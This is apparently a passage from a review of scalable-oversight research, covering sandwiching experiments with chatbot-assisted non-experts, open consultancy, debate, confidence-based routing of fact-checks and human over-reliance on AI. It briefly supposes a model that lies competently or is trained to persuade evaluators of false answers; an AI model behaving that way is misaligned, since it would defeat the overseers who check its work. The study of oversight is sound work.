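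In notes to the transcript, Collins challenges readers to work out his next question before reading it. He writes that those who can't know less than he does, even if his clear account of the science made them feel they knew as much. A definition of power recycling would help only someone who already suspected that it mattered.

### What written questions can measure

Researchers often test overseers with written questions because these are easy to score. Such questions may capture the gap in vocabulary better than the gap in tacit knowledge, since they contain only what someone has put into words. This is surely true for manual skills. Hong and colleagues point out that biology benchmarks, on which models outperform experts, do not test whether anyone can do the work in a laboratory.

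The claim is weaker for the tacit knowledge that people use when they read. Collins's second test used only written answers, and specialists still scored their own colleagues 8 points above the astronomers and astrophysicists. Vocabulary probably doesn't explain all of the gap, since the best of the astronomers had attended seminars on gravitational waves and reviewed papers about them. The physicists in the problem-sorting studies also relied on features that the written problems didn't mention. Even algebra involves tacit rules, as Collins argued in 1974. Pupils learn when x stands for the same thing and when it doesn't, although nobody could list every case.

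Written questions don't isolate the effect of vocabulary either. A layperson who approves a wrong answer may have misunderstood a word, lacked a fact or failed to connect two facts. Researchers could separate vocabulary from the other causes by having laypeople judge the same answers in technical and in plain language. If plain language raised their accuracy from 50% to 60% while experts scored 90%, vocabulary would account for 10 points of the 40-point gap.

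Specialists may also use information that no rewording of a text would reveal. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper linking gravitational waves he claimed to have detected with bursts of gamma rays. Collins, who had read the paper, asked physicists in the field about it and found that none of them had. Weber's reputation had fallen so far that they ignored it, although to outsiders it looked like a major discovery. Their low opinion of Weber guided their judgment, though it did not prove him wrong, and an overseer who had only the paper would not have known about his reputation.

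## The first experiment with chatbot-assisted non-experts

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues tried the sandwiching design with a chatbot and written questions. They wanted to know whether careful people would do badly on the questions without help, and much better if they could talk to a model. They deliberately kept the technique simple, letting participants chat with the model however they liked and then choose an answer.

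Most of the questions discussed here come from MMLU, a set of almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected them from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

### Five people, one model and 100 questions

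The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited ten people, five for MMLU and five for a reading task. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The model had 52 billion parameters, and its developers had trained it on human preferences to be a helpful assistant.

The MMLU participants saw the question beside an empty chat window and decided for themselves what to tell the model about it. They could also clear the conversation from the model's memory. This was useful because the model rarely contradicted itself, so one mistake tended to shape its later replies. For each answer, participants chose one of five confidence levels, from 25% to 100%.

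After each question, participants saw the correct answer, which the full sandwiching design does not allow. Bowman and colleagues made this exception so that participants could find out which approaches worked. They doubted that participants learned much about the subjects this way, because the questions were so varied. Accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, but participants could still have learned early on when to trust the model.

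The reading task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Each text is about 5,000 words long and normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question. The model had the whole text. Participants were short of time in this task, since most educated adults could answer the questions after reading the text properly.

### A gain of about ten points

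| Who answers | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (QuALITY: people without a time limit) | 90% | 93.5% |

For the best MMLU prompting, the researchers showed the model five sample questions with answers. The model then wrote out its reasoning 20 times and gave the answer from the attempt rated highest by a second model, which was trained to predict human preferences. The oversight gain on MMLU was 9.8 percentage points (75.4 − 65.6) over this stronger baseline and 18.2 points over the model's direct answers.

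The gain of 9.8 points closes 40% of the gap between the model and the experts, assuming experts score 90%. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) estimated that figure in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, using the scores of the top 5% of real exam candidates where they could find them and an educated guess elsewhere. If experts would score 80%, the same gain would close 68% of the gap.

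Hendrycks and colleagues report that crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5% on MMLU. The 2022 participants were therefore unusually well informed for laypeople, even before they had help.

The scores in the table also come from different questions. Participants answered one random sample with the model and another without it, while the model answered the full set from which both samples came. An easy sample would raise every participant's score, and chance can easily shift a score on 100 questions by four or five points. A ten-point gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

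### How participants questioned the model

Participants learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They found it useful to ask for specific facts and definitions before asking about the question as a whole. One wrote that this helped them avoid being "primed into believing false answers".

One question, for example, was about the legal name for a deed clause that limited what later owners could build on the land. The participant asked the model what each of the four options meant, then which one fitted a restriction on lot size and type of housing. The participant then cleared the conversation and gave the model the full question. The model answered "negative covenant" both times, which was correct. Unlike in the clarithromycin and warfarin example, knowing what each term meant was enough to answer the question.

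Participants also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation between questions, to see whether the model was consistent. This failed on a question about which form of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. In one conversation, the model rejected laissez-faire leadership and answered that the group with a democratic leader had been the most productive. In the next, it rejected authoritarian leadership and named a "participative" style instead. The participant chose democratic leadership, but the correct answer was authoritarian. The model's replies differed on which style came first, but neither put authoritarian leadership first, so comparing them could not reveal the answer.

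On the reading task, participants had a better way to check the model's answers. They asked it to quote the passage that contained the answer, then searched the text for the quotation.

Access to the model raised participants' average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%. They were slightly underconfident without help and slightly overconfident with it. Bowman and colleagues also combined the participants' answers to each question in a vote weighted by confidence. With the model's help, this vote was right on 78 of the 100 MMLU questions. It had maximum confidence in its answers to 84 of the 100, and 81% of those answers were right. This means about 16 of its 22 errors had maximum confidence, so someone who rechecked only the less certain answers would have found about six errors.

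### The participants left out of the results

The scores for participants are averages over four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each task who did far better than the others without help (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY). Both had beaten the model's best result, so they did not fit the sandwiching setup, which needs non-experts who do worse than the model. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but their other interactions with the two suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

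Excluding the fifth participant is a reasonable way to keep to the design, but it makes the results look better. With all five people included, the average unassisted MMLU score would rise from 57.2% to 62.6%. To show any oversight gain, the fifth participant would have had to beat their own unassisted 84%, rather than the model's 65.6%. If the model had made no difference to that person's score, the average gain across five people would have been about 7.8 points instead of 9.8. It would have been lower still if the model's answers had led them to abandon correct ones. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions make it harder to see cases where assistance fails to help. Later researchers could avoid the problem by screening people on separate questions before the experiment.

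### Longer conversations and lower accuracy

If careful questioning of the model helped participants, longer conversations might lead to better answers. Recchia and colleagues checked this in the original data and in the original team's replication, and found the opposite on MMLU. In the original data, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In the replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

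Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer in the original data and 15% lower odds in the replication. Starting from an accuracy of 75%, five more messages would correspond to an accuracy of about 68% at the original rate and 57% at the replication's rate. In both datasets, participants who cleared the conversation at least once were also less likely to answer correctly.

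Talking to the model didn't necessarily make people less accurate. Hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, and people who already knew an answer had little reason to ask about it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain on MMLU may have come from people answering questions themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. On QuALITY, they found no significant relationship between conversation length and accuracy in either dataset.

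### What knowing or deferring would score

A rough calculation, which comes from neither paper, shows how far this strategy could go. Suppose participants know the answer to a share k of the questions and guess among the four options on the rest. Their unaided accuracy h is then:

h = k + (1 − k)/4

On MMLU, h was 57.2%, which makes k about 0.43. Now suppose participants keep the answers they know and copy the model's answer everywhere else. If the model's accuracy is m, their assisted accuracy a becomes:

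a = k + (1 − k) × m = 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 75.6%

The observed score was 75.4%. Participants could therefore have done this well without noticing any of the model's mistakes, as long as they recognised which answers they already knew.

On QuALITY, k is about 0.31 and the predicted score is 72%, below the observed 76.8%. Participants may have beaten the prediction by checking quotations against the text or by asking the chatbot good questions. If they got answers as accurate as those from the best prompting, the predicted score would rise to 77.3%.

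The calculation assumes that people are always right when they think they know an answer. If they are wrong in 10% of those cases, the MMLU prediction falls to about 73%. If they never know an answer outright and only lean towards the right one, they would defer to the model on every question and score its 57.2%. A score of 75.4% would then require some other skill.

It also assumes that the model's errors are independent of what people know. If people and the model find the same questions easy, the model will be less accurate on the questions where people defer to it. For example, if the model correctly answers 70% of the questions people know, its overall score of 57.2% means it answers only about 48% of the others correctly. The prediction then drops to 70%, and the remaining five points need another explanation, such as participants catching some of the model's errors.

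Research on other tasks gives mixed support for the independence of human and model errors. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved, although one recent model solved 72.5% of the puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) found that models sometimes fail Japanese quiz questions that most people find easy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that human and AI errors hardly overlapped on one dataset. The overlap in the 2022 experiment could lie anywhere in this range, so the close match between 75.6% and 75.4% is partly luck.

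Participants also did not follow the strategy literally. They sent several messages per question, more than they needed to copy an answer. The calculation shows only that they could have earned their score without any ability to detect errors.

### The same exam with later chatbots

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) was a much larger study, with 396 MMLU questions and 650 online workers, who used either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Workers couldn't paste the question into the chat. The table shows the results for GPT-4o when workers could consult it immediately. The last column shows the result of applying the know-or-defer calculation to the first two columns of scores.

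| Subject | Workers alone | GPT-4o alone | Workers with GPT-4o | Know-or-defer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| High school mathematics | 41% | 85% | 70% | 88% |
| College mathematics | 28% | 73% | 52% | 74% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | 98% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 79% | 90% |

In four of the five subjects, workers with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone, so the oversight gain was negative. In the fifth, moral scenarios, the gain was positive but small enough to be due to chance. Workers with GPT-4o also scored below the know-or-defer prediction in every subject. Workers with Llama did too, except in physics, where workers in one version of the study roughly matched it.

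The main problem seems to have been how workers put their questions to GPT-4o. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly by itself but that workers got wrong with its help. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. Workers often asked a related but different question, for instance by leaving out information that a mathematics problem needed, so those who deferred to GPT-4o accepted an answer to the wrong question.

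Some of the evidence fits the idea that people defer to the model when they don't know the answer. In pilot studies, most workers found the college questions too hard and tended to accept the model's first answer without much discussion. In one pilot, workers changed a wrong answer to a right one 66 times, and in 63 of those cases the new answer was the model's. In the main study, workers who first answered alone then corrected 54% of their wrong answers with the model's help, but changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

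*ChatBench* also raises a doubt about the 2022 baseline. Bowman and colleagues measured the model's direct score by checking which answer letter it gave the highest probability. When Chang and colleagues showed GPT-4o sample questions and made it answer with only a letter, it scored 49% on high school mathematics, compared with 85% when it could answer freely. The 2022 model was very different, so the method may have lowered its score less. But if 57.2% understates what participants would have got by giving the model the full question, they gained less than 18 points over the model alone. The know-or-defer prediction would also be higher. With the 65.6% from the best prompting, it would be about 80%, more than participants achieved.

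### Combining knowledge is different from catching errors

The 2022 experiment shows that non-experts and a model can do better together than either does alone when each can answer questions the other can't. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes this as the benefit of decorrelated errors, meaning errors that tend to fall on different questions. In practice, a person who knows some law and history can overrule a model when it gets questions on those subjects wrong.

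The voting results suggest that assisted participants often made the same mistakes as each other on MMLU. Combining participants' answers by vote raised accuracy from 57.2% to 66% without the model, but only from 75.4% to 78% with it. On QuALITY, where people could check the model against the text, voting raised assisted accuracy from 76.8% to 86%. Participants who accept the same false claim from a model can't correct each other by voting, although some of the MMLU questions may have been hard for everyone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found more direct evidence of this effect, since people's errors were more similar to the model's when they had AI assistance.

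Combining knowledge also helps less as models improve. Under the know-or-defer strategy, the advantage over the model alone is:

a − m = k × (1 − m)

This is the share of questions that people can answer and the model gets wrong. With k at 0.43, it is 18 points when the model scores 57.2% and about 2 points when the model scores 95%. It falls to zero once the model correctly answers every question its overseers can. Overseers can then improve on the model only by noticing errors in answers they could not have given themselves.

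An overall accuracy score can't show whether participants can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. To measure that, researchers need to ask questions that participants can't answer alone, then compare how often they accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones. Someone who accepts 90% of both isn't telling them apart, even if their total score is high. Recchia and colleagues designed their own experiments around questions that laypeople were unlikely to be able to answer.

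## Later experiments in law, surgery and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues took the questions for their own experiments from contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, subjects in which laypeople would rarely know enough to overrule the model.

Lojban is a constructed language with a grammar based on formal logic. Most adults have picked up a little law and medicine from the news or their own lives, but hardly anyone has learned Lojban. Lojban also suits experiments because a computer program can check whether a sentence is grammatical. For their first study, Recchia and colleagues generated random grammatical sentences and scrambled the words to make wrong options. A program then confirmed that each pair had exactly one valid sentence, so the reference answers didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

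The law questions came from a preparation book for the US bar exam, and the medical ones from a surgery textbook. The researchers cut each question down to one right and one wrong answer, and chose the questions so that the model alone answered exactly 75% correctly in every subject. They told participants that the model was usually right, but not always.

### Open consultancy as a baseline

Both studies used open consultancy, where the model chooses an answer and argues for it to the overseer. In many earlier experiments, the experimenter assigned the model an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time. Judges in those experiments were less accurate than judges who heard a debate, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). But an overseer who always agrees with such a consultant scores only 50%, so a technique can outperform this kind of consultancy without being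 very good.

Open consultancy is harder to beat, because overseers can match the model's accuracy by copying its answers. It is also closer to how people use AI, since they usually ask a model for its best answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which an oversight technique had beaten open consultancy.

The term comes from Roger, who proposed a more demanding version in 2024. In that version, the model is also trained with a reward for getting evaluators to believe its answer, so it learns to argue persuasively. Recchia and colleagues left out this training, which probably made their consultant easier to resist. For training, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also compares debate with a consultant that doesn't have to defend false answers.

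### Questioning the chatbot

In the first study, 192 online participants in the UK each answered four two-choice questions, one from each subject. They gave a probability for each option, talked to the chatbot GPT-3.5, and then gave their probabilities again. They weren't allowed to search the web. The instructions included the questioning methods that had seemed to help participants in 2022. Participants typically spent about seven minutes on a question.

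Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. The model scored 75%, so the oversight gain was minus 4 points. Participants also fell short of the roughly 77.5% that the know-or-defer rule predicts for these questions.

Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model got wrong when asked directly. Participants answered 72 of these questions correctly, or 37.5%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have answered about 82% of the other 576 questions correctly. They therefore avoided 72 of the model's errors but failed to accept about 100 of its right answers.

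Participants still trusted the model's answer somewhat more when it was right. Someone who began undecided and shifted by the average amount would have ended up 82% confident in the answer when it was right and 69% when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to find out how people had avoided the model's errors. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer, although it had chosen the wrong one when the researchers tested it. In another 12, something other than successful questioning explained the result. For example, six people had learned nothing useful, and four seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant.

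In the remaining 40 of the 192 conversations (21%), participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies to different questions, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail with a model that lies competently or with one whose false claims are consistent with each other.

### Arguments for both answers

Before the conversation, half the participants read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. The researchers hoped this would reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes. Psychologists had found in 1984 that asking people to consider the opposite view could reduce this bias.

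People who read both arguments scored 73%, and people who didn't scored 69%. The two groups' improvements in accuracy did not differ reliably. The group without the arguments did significantly worse than the model's 75%, but chance could explain the other group's shortfall.

The arguments did seem to help on the questions that the model got wrong, where participants who had read them were more accurate. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times. These were only a quarter of the questions, so even a 20-point advantage on them would raise total accuracy by just 5 points. Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss on the questions that the model got right.

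This is the study's most encouraging result, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and it covers only 96 questions per group. Participants who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall than the other group, apparently because the other group trusted the model more and the model was usually right.

The researchers also told half of the participants that they would earn a £6 bonus if GPT-3.5 answered new questions at least 10 percentage points more accurately when it imitated their way of questioning. The offer made no detectable difference to accuracy, and nobody earned the bonus. Imitating the most successful participant raised the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. That person had held very long conversations, and Recchia and colleagues think the method worked by giving the model more chances to correct itself.

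### Twenty minutes of web research

Participants in the first study had little time and nothing to check the model against. For the second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK who had already done a short version of the task. Each answered the same 48 questions over several weeks and received at least $17.50 per question. The researchers reworded the law and surgery questions so that a web search wouldn't find the originals, and specialists confirmed that the answers were still correct.

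For each question, participants first gave their own probabilities. They then read an answer in which GPT-4 explained its reasoning, and adjusted their probabilities. Next, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI chatbots, and gave their final probabilities. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help people check its answer.

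In the Lojban questions, participants now had to choose the better of two translations. One pair of options for "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku*, explaining that it means "cry" and that *krixa* means "scream". Its first two suggestions for research were to look up those words. A screen recording shows one participant searching for both and finding an online Lojban dictionary, which defines *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling. A non-expert can check this answer in a few minutes, but in the law questions, someone might find the right rule and still not know whether an exception applied.

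| Who answers | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% | – |
| Participants with GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% | 4 points |
| Participants who also had research guidance | 73% | 6 points |
| Ten people with web research only | 73% | 12 points |

Participants with GPT-4's answer did no better than GPT-4 alone, and the guidance didn't help. The one-point difference between the two main groups could easily be due to chance.

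The standard deviations suggest that the similar averages had different causes. People who saw GPT-4's answer had scores close together, as one would expect if they mostly copied it. Scores varied much more among the ten people without AI help. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost everyone in that study.

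AI help may still make a difference. The unassisted group had only ten people, so its average is uncertain by about nine points in either direction. The researchers also recruited this group separately instead of assigning people to it at random, so its members may have differed from the other participants in skill or effort.

The result suggests that web research could provide useful information about these questions, although participants who also had GPT-4's answer did not manage to combine the two usefully.

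### When research finds nothing wrong

Reading GPT-4's answer made participants more confident in it, and researching the question made them more confident still. Their confidence rose even when GPT-4 was wrong, though by less.

Recchia and colleagues collected participants' explanations after each question, and these show how this could happen. Many participants treated finding no evidence against an answer as a reason to believe it. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Another used GPT-4's suggested questions to look for a mismatch and found none. GPT-4's answer was wrong in both cases.

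This reasoning is sometimes correct. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 75 are right, and a person's research exposes 5 of the 25 wrong ones. The person should now be 79% confident in each of the remaining 95 answers, up from 75%. Those 95 include 20 wrong answers, and it is reasonable for the person's confidence in these to rise slightly too.

But average confidence across all 25 wrong answers should still fall. Confidence would drop to zero for the 5 exposed answers and rise to 79% for the other 20, for an average of about 63%. In the study, average confidence rose, so participants seem to have overestimated how likely their research was to expose an error.

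Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that participants became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. A wrong legal answer may describe a rule correctly and then misapply it, so someone who looks up the rule will find the description accurate.

Some participants may not have understood what they found. One wrote that their research on a legal question had not brought them close to an answer, and that they "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". That person was deferring to a source that was usually right, rather than misreading evidence in its favour. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning some people to do their research before seeing the model's answer. If confirmation bias is the main problem, those people should catch more of the model's errors.

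### Weak guidance and limited effort

The guidance may have failed because much of it was poor. Specialists reviewed GPT-4's suggestions for the 12 questions it had answered incorrectly. They judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction. Among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. The guidance was worst for Lojban, with 4 useful suggestions out of 18, and best for surgery, with 10 out of 18.

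Every set of six suggestions contained at least one useful one, but participants could not reliably tell which. Following all six also took time away from their own ideas. GPT-4 was in a poor position to help because it had to suggest where its own answer might be wrong without being told that it was. The result is therefore better evidence about this particular guidance than about structured help in general.

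Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation. The researchers ran the study in two waves and offered $15 for each correct answer in the second. They also told people they could spend more than 20 minutes on a question, though few did. Participants without guidance scored 74% in both waves.

In the first wave, the participants with guidance scored 72%, significantly below the 74% of those without it. In the second wave, those with guidance scored 75%. The bonus might have made them use the guidance more critically. But the instructions also changed, and because only 39 people took part in the second wave, the improvement could be due to chance.

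Recchia and colleagues also tried to teach a later model, GPT-4o, to research questions as the two top-scoring participants had, both of whom had worked without AI help. They fine-tuned it on 72 records of those participants' searches. The model could then imitate their research, but this didn't make its answers more accurate than when it was simply asked the question.

### Participants with relevant experience

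Some participants had relevant experience. Of the 116 people in the second study, including the ten without AI help, 16 reported professional experience in medicine and 10 in law, and three had learned a constructed language. None of these kinds of experience, nor native-level English, had a statistically significant effect on the probabilities participants assigned to the correct answers.

The test could easily have missed a real benefit because the numbers were so small. It also measured the effect of medical experience across all 48 questions, although only 12 were about surgery. If experience raised someone's accuracy by 20 points on those 12 questions and made no difference to the others, their overall accuracy would rise by only 5 points. The "professional experience" category also included students and people from every branch of medicine, many of whom may have known little about surgery.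 The null result is therefore very weak evidence that specialist knowledge doesn't help overseers.

### Newer models and a full debate

Both models in these studies date from the first half of 2023. Newer models would get more of the questions right, and people might find their remaining errors harder to spot. The two-choice format also makes the task easier than most real oversight, since anyone who can rule out one option knows the other is correct. Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about scalable oversight in general, because they tested only simple techniques and did not try multi-round debate.

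Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested such a debate with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Their five experiments had 507 human participants. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, read or took part in an exchange about them, and chose again. About half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

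Participants who read a three-round debate between two copies of the model improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve, but it also finished about 9 points ahead.

This is evidence that debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs, but it doesn't show that debate works better than open consultancy, because Carro and colleagues assigned the consultant a side. It therefore argued for the false statement about as often as for the true one. They also gave the same pairs of statements to five commercial models that they considered weaker than Claude Opus 4.5. Before reading any debate, these models chose the true statement between 85% and 93% of the time. Participants could have done far better by copying any one of these models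 than they did after reading a debate.

Participants' confidence predicted their accuracy better in this study than it did after the freelancers' web research. Participants who read debates, including those who later discussed them in groups, answered correctly 61% of the time. They gave about a quarter of their answers with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and 75% of those were correct. Confidence may have been more informative because debates give people the case against each answer, which the freelancers had to find for themselves, but the two studies also used different questions and models.

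## Structured help for non-expert checkers

AI-written research guidance did not help the freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues. Researchers can instead help non-experts by giving them only the cases where they are likely to do better than the AI, or by showing them the AI's evidence without its conclusion.

### What usually happens when people and AI work together

The meta-analysis mentioned earlier, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), drew 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed every difference in standard deviations. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than people alone or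 AI alone, whichever did better.

The combination of people and AI beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. One research team had tried the same design on several tasks with an AI that was 73% accurate. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own 73%. At identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

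In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, and those from 2022–23 showed no overall effect. The same team's later synthesis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers. Its results were similar, with people and AI together doing 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone and 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage.

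In the newer studies, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. This is only a correlation across very different experiments, but it suggests that having a person review every AI answer may be a poor way to use both.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a different division of work in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The task was to judge the accuracy of each of 1,918 sentences from answers the Gemini chatbot had given to real users. For the expert reference, three raters trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and the majority verdict counted as correct.

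The non-experts came from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. The researchers had screened them for general competence, but not for skill at fact-checking. In a talk called *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers, one of the researchers, described the set-up as a kind of sandwich, in which the AI was better at fact-checking than the non-experts but worse than experts.

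The researchers had trained the AI, a version of Gemini, on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence about each one and selected word-for-word quotations. It then explained whether the quotations supported each claim and rated the whole sentence as accurate or inaccurate.

The AI's confidence determined who had the final say:

1. The AI fact-checks the same sentence 50 times. A program discards any reports in the wrong format, which leaves about 33 on average.
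2. The most common rating becomes the AI's rating. The share of the remaining reports that gave this rating is its confidence.
3. If the confidence is above 0.62, the AI's rating stands and nobody checks it.
4. Otherwise, several people rate the sentence and the majority decides.

For example, if 30 of 33 reports rate a sentence as accurate, the confidence is 0.91 and the AI's rating stands. If only 20 do, the confidence is 0.61 and people decide.

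| Who rates the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People judged only 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, so people got about 30 more sentences right. That accounts for the gain of 1.6 percentage points over the AI alone. Although the AI was more accurate overall, routing sent people sentences on which they were more accurate than the AI, and the 2024 meta-analysis found that combinations do well under this condition.

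Routing can't correct an error that the AI makes confidently. The published percentages work out to about 236 AI errors, of which about 111 were in the 280 sentences that people checked. The other 125 or so were in sentences that nobody checked, so total accuracy would have reached only about 93.5% even if people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly.

The method also depends on the AI being less accurate when it is less confident, as it was here. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences, but other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

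### Showing the evidence or the conclusion

The DeepMind researchers then asked what people should see when they rate a doubtful sentence. They ran ten versions of the task, with an average of 72 different people in each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's report. The table shows three of the groups' accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The 45% is an estimate worked out from the other published figures.

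| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and ratings | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and didn't reduce accuracy when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and ratings helped even more when the AI was right, but made people much less accurate when it was wrong, which the researchers call over-reliance.

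People were best at telling the AI's right ratings from its wrong ones when they saw search results and quotations but not the full report. Without help, their ratings matched about 71% of the AI's right ratings and 39% of its wrong ones, a difference of 33 points before rounding. With search results and quotations, they matched 79% and 36%, a difference of 43 points. With the full report, they matched 86% and about 55%, a difference of about 31 points. Adding the AI's reasoning and ratings mostly persuaded people to agree with it, even when it was wrong.

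Showing people the AI's rating together with its confidence also caused over-reliance, even though the confidence scores were fairly accurate. People who saw only the rating did worse than unassisted people when the AI was wrong, but the difference could be due to chance.

Neither a list of search results without selected quotations nor a simple debate had much effect in either direction. In the debate, people saw one report arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not. This group scored 64.9% overall, which was not significantly different from the score without help. The researchers suspect that many people in the group ignored the text, which was about twice as long as any other group's. They also hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

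Evidence stopped helping as people gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the low-confidence sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%. Search results and quotations did not improve on that, and the full report with confidence scores lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

This also casts doubt on the 91.3% in the first table. The raters who produced that result could have taken part in earlier rounds, while the raters who produced the 89.3% were new to the task. When practised raters later worked without help, routing reached 90.3%, so practice may explain much of the two-point improvement. The ten-group experiment is stronger evidence for showing quotations because its groups worked at the same time.

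Paying people for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance on the AI. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and ratings still did significantly worse than unassisted people when the AI was wrong.

### Whether people use the evidence

Evidence can help only if people look at it. In an earlier question-answering study, people opened at least one of the sources behind an AI's answer only 22–28% of the time. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made sources easier to check by letting people click to reveal two source documents on the same screen as the AI's verdict. They asked 208 online workers to evaluate eight claims each and decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

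Participants said the documents were their most useful source of information, regardless of whether the AI was right or explained its answer. They used the documents less often when they also had an explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. Participants who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations and less on the documents, so the people most likely to accept a wrong answer may be the least likely to check it. The sources participants called useful may also not be the ones that made their judgments more accurate.

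Explanations may help more when people can learn how reliable they are. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis according to whether participants found out the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, human–AI combinations did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or AI alone. With both, they did 0.30 better, but this estimate comes from only 24 results and is uncertain enough that there may be no benefit. None of the experiments varied the feedback itself, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

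Overseers of a superhuman system could get such feedback only by practising on easier questions, and the AI might make different kinds of mistakes on the harder ones.

### Steering the work with simple questions

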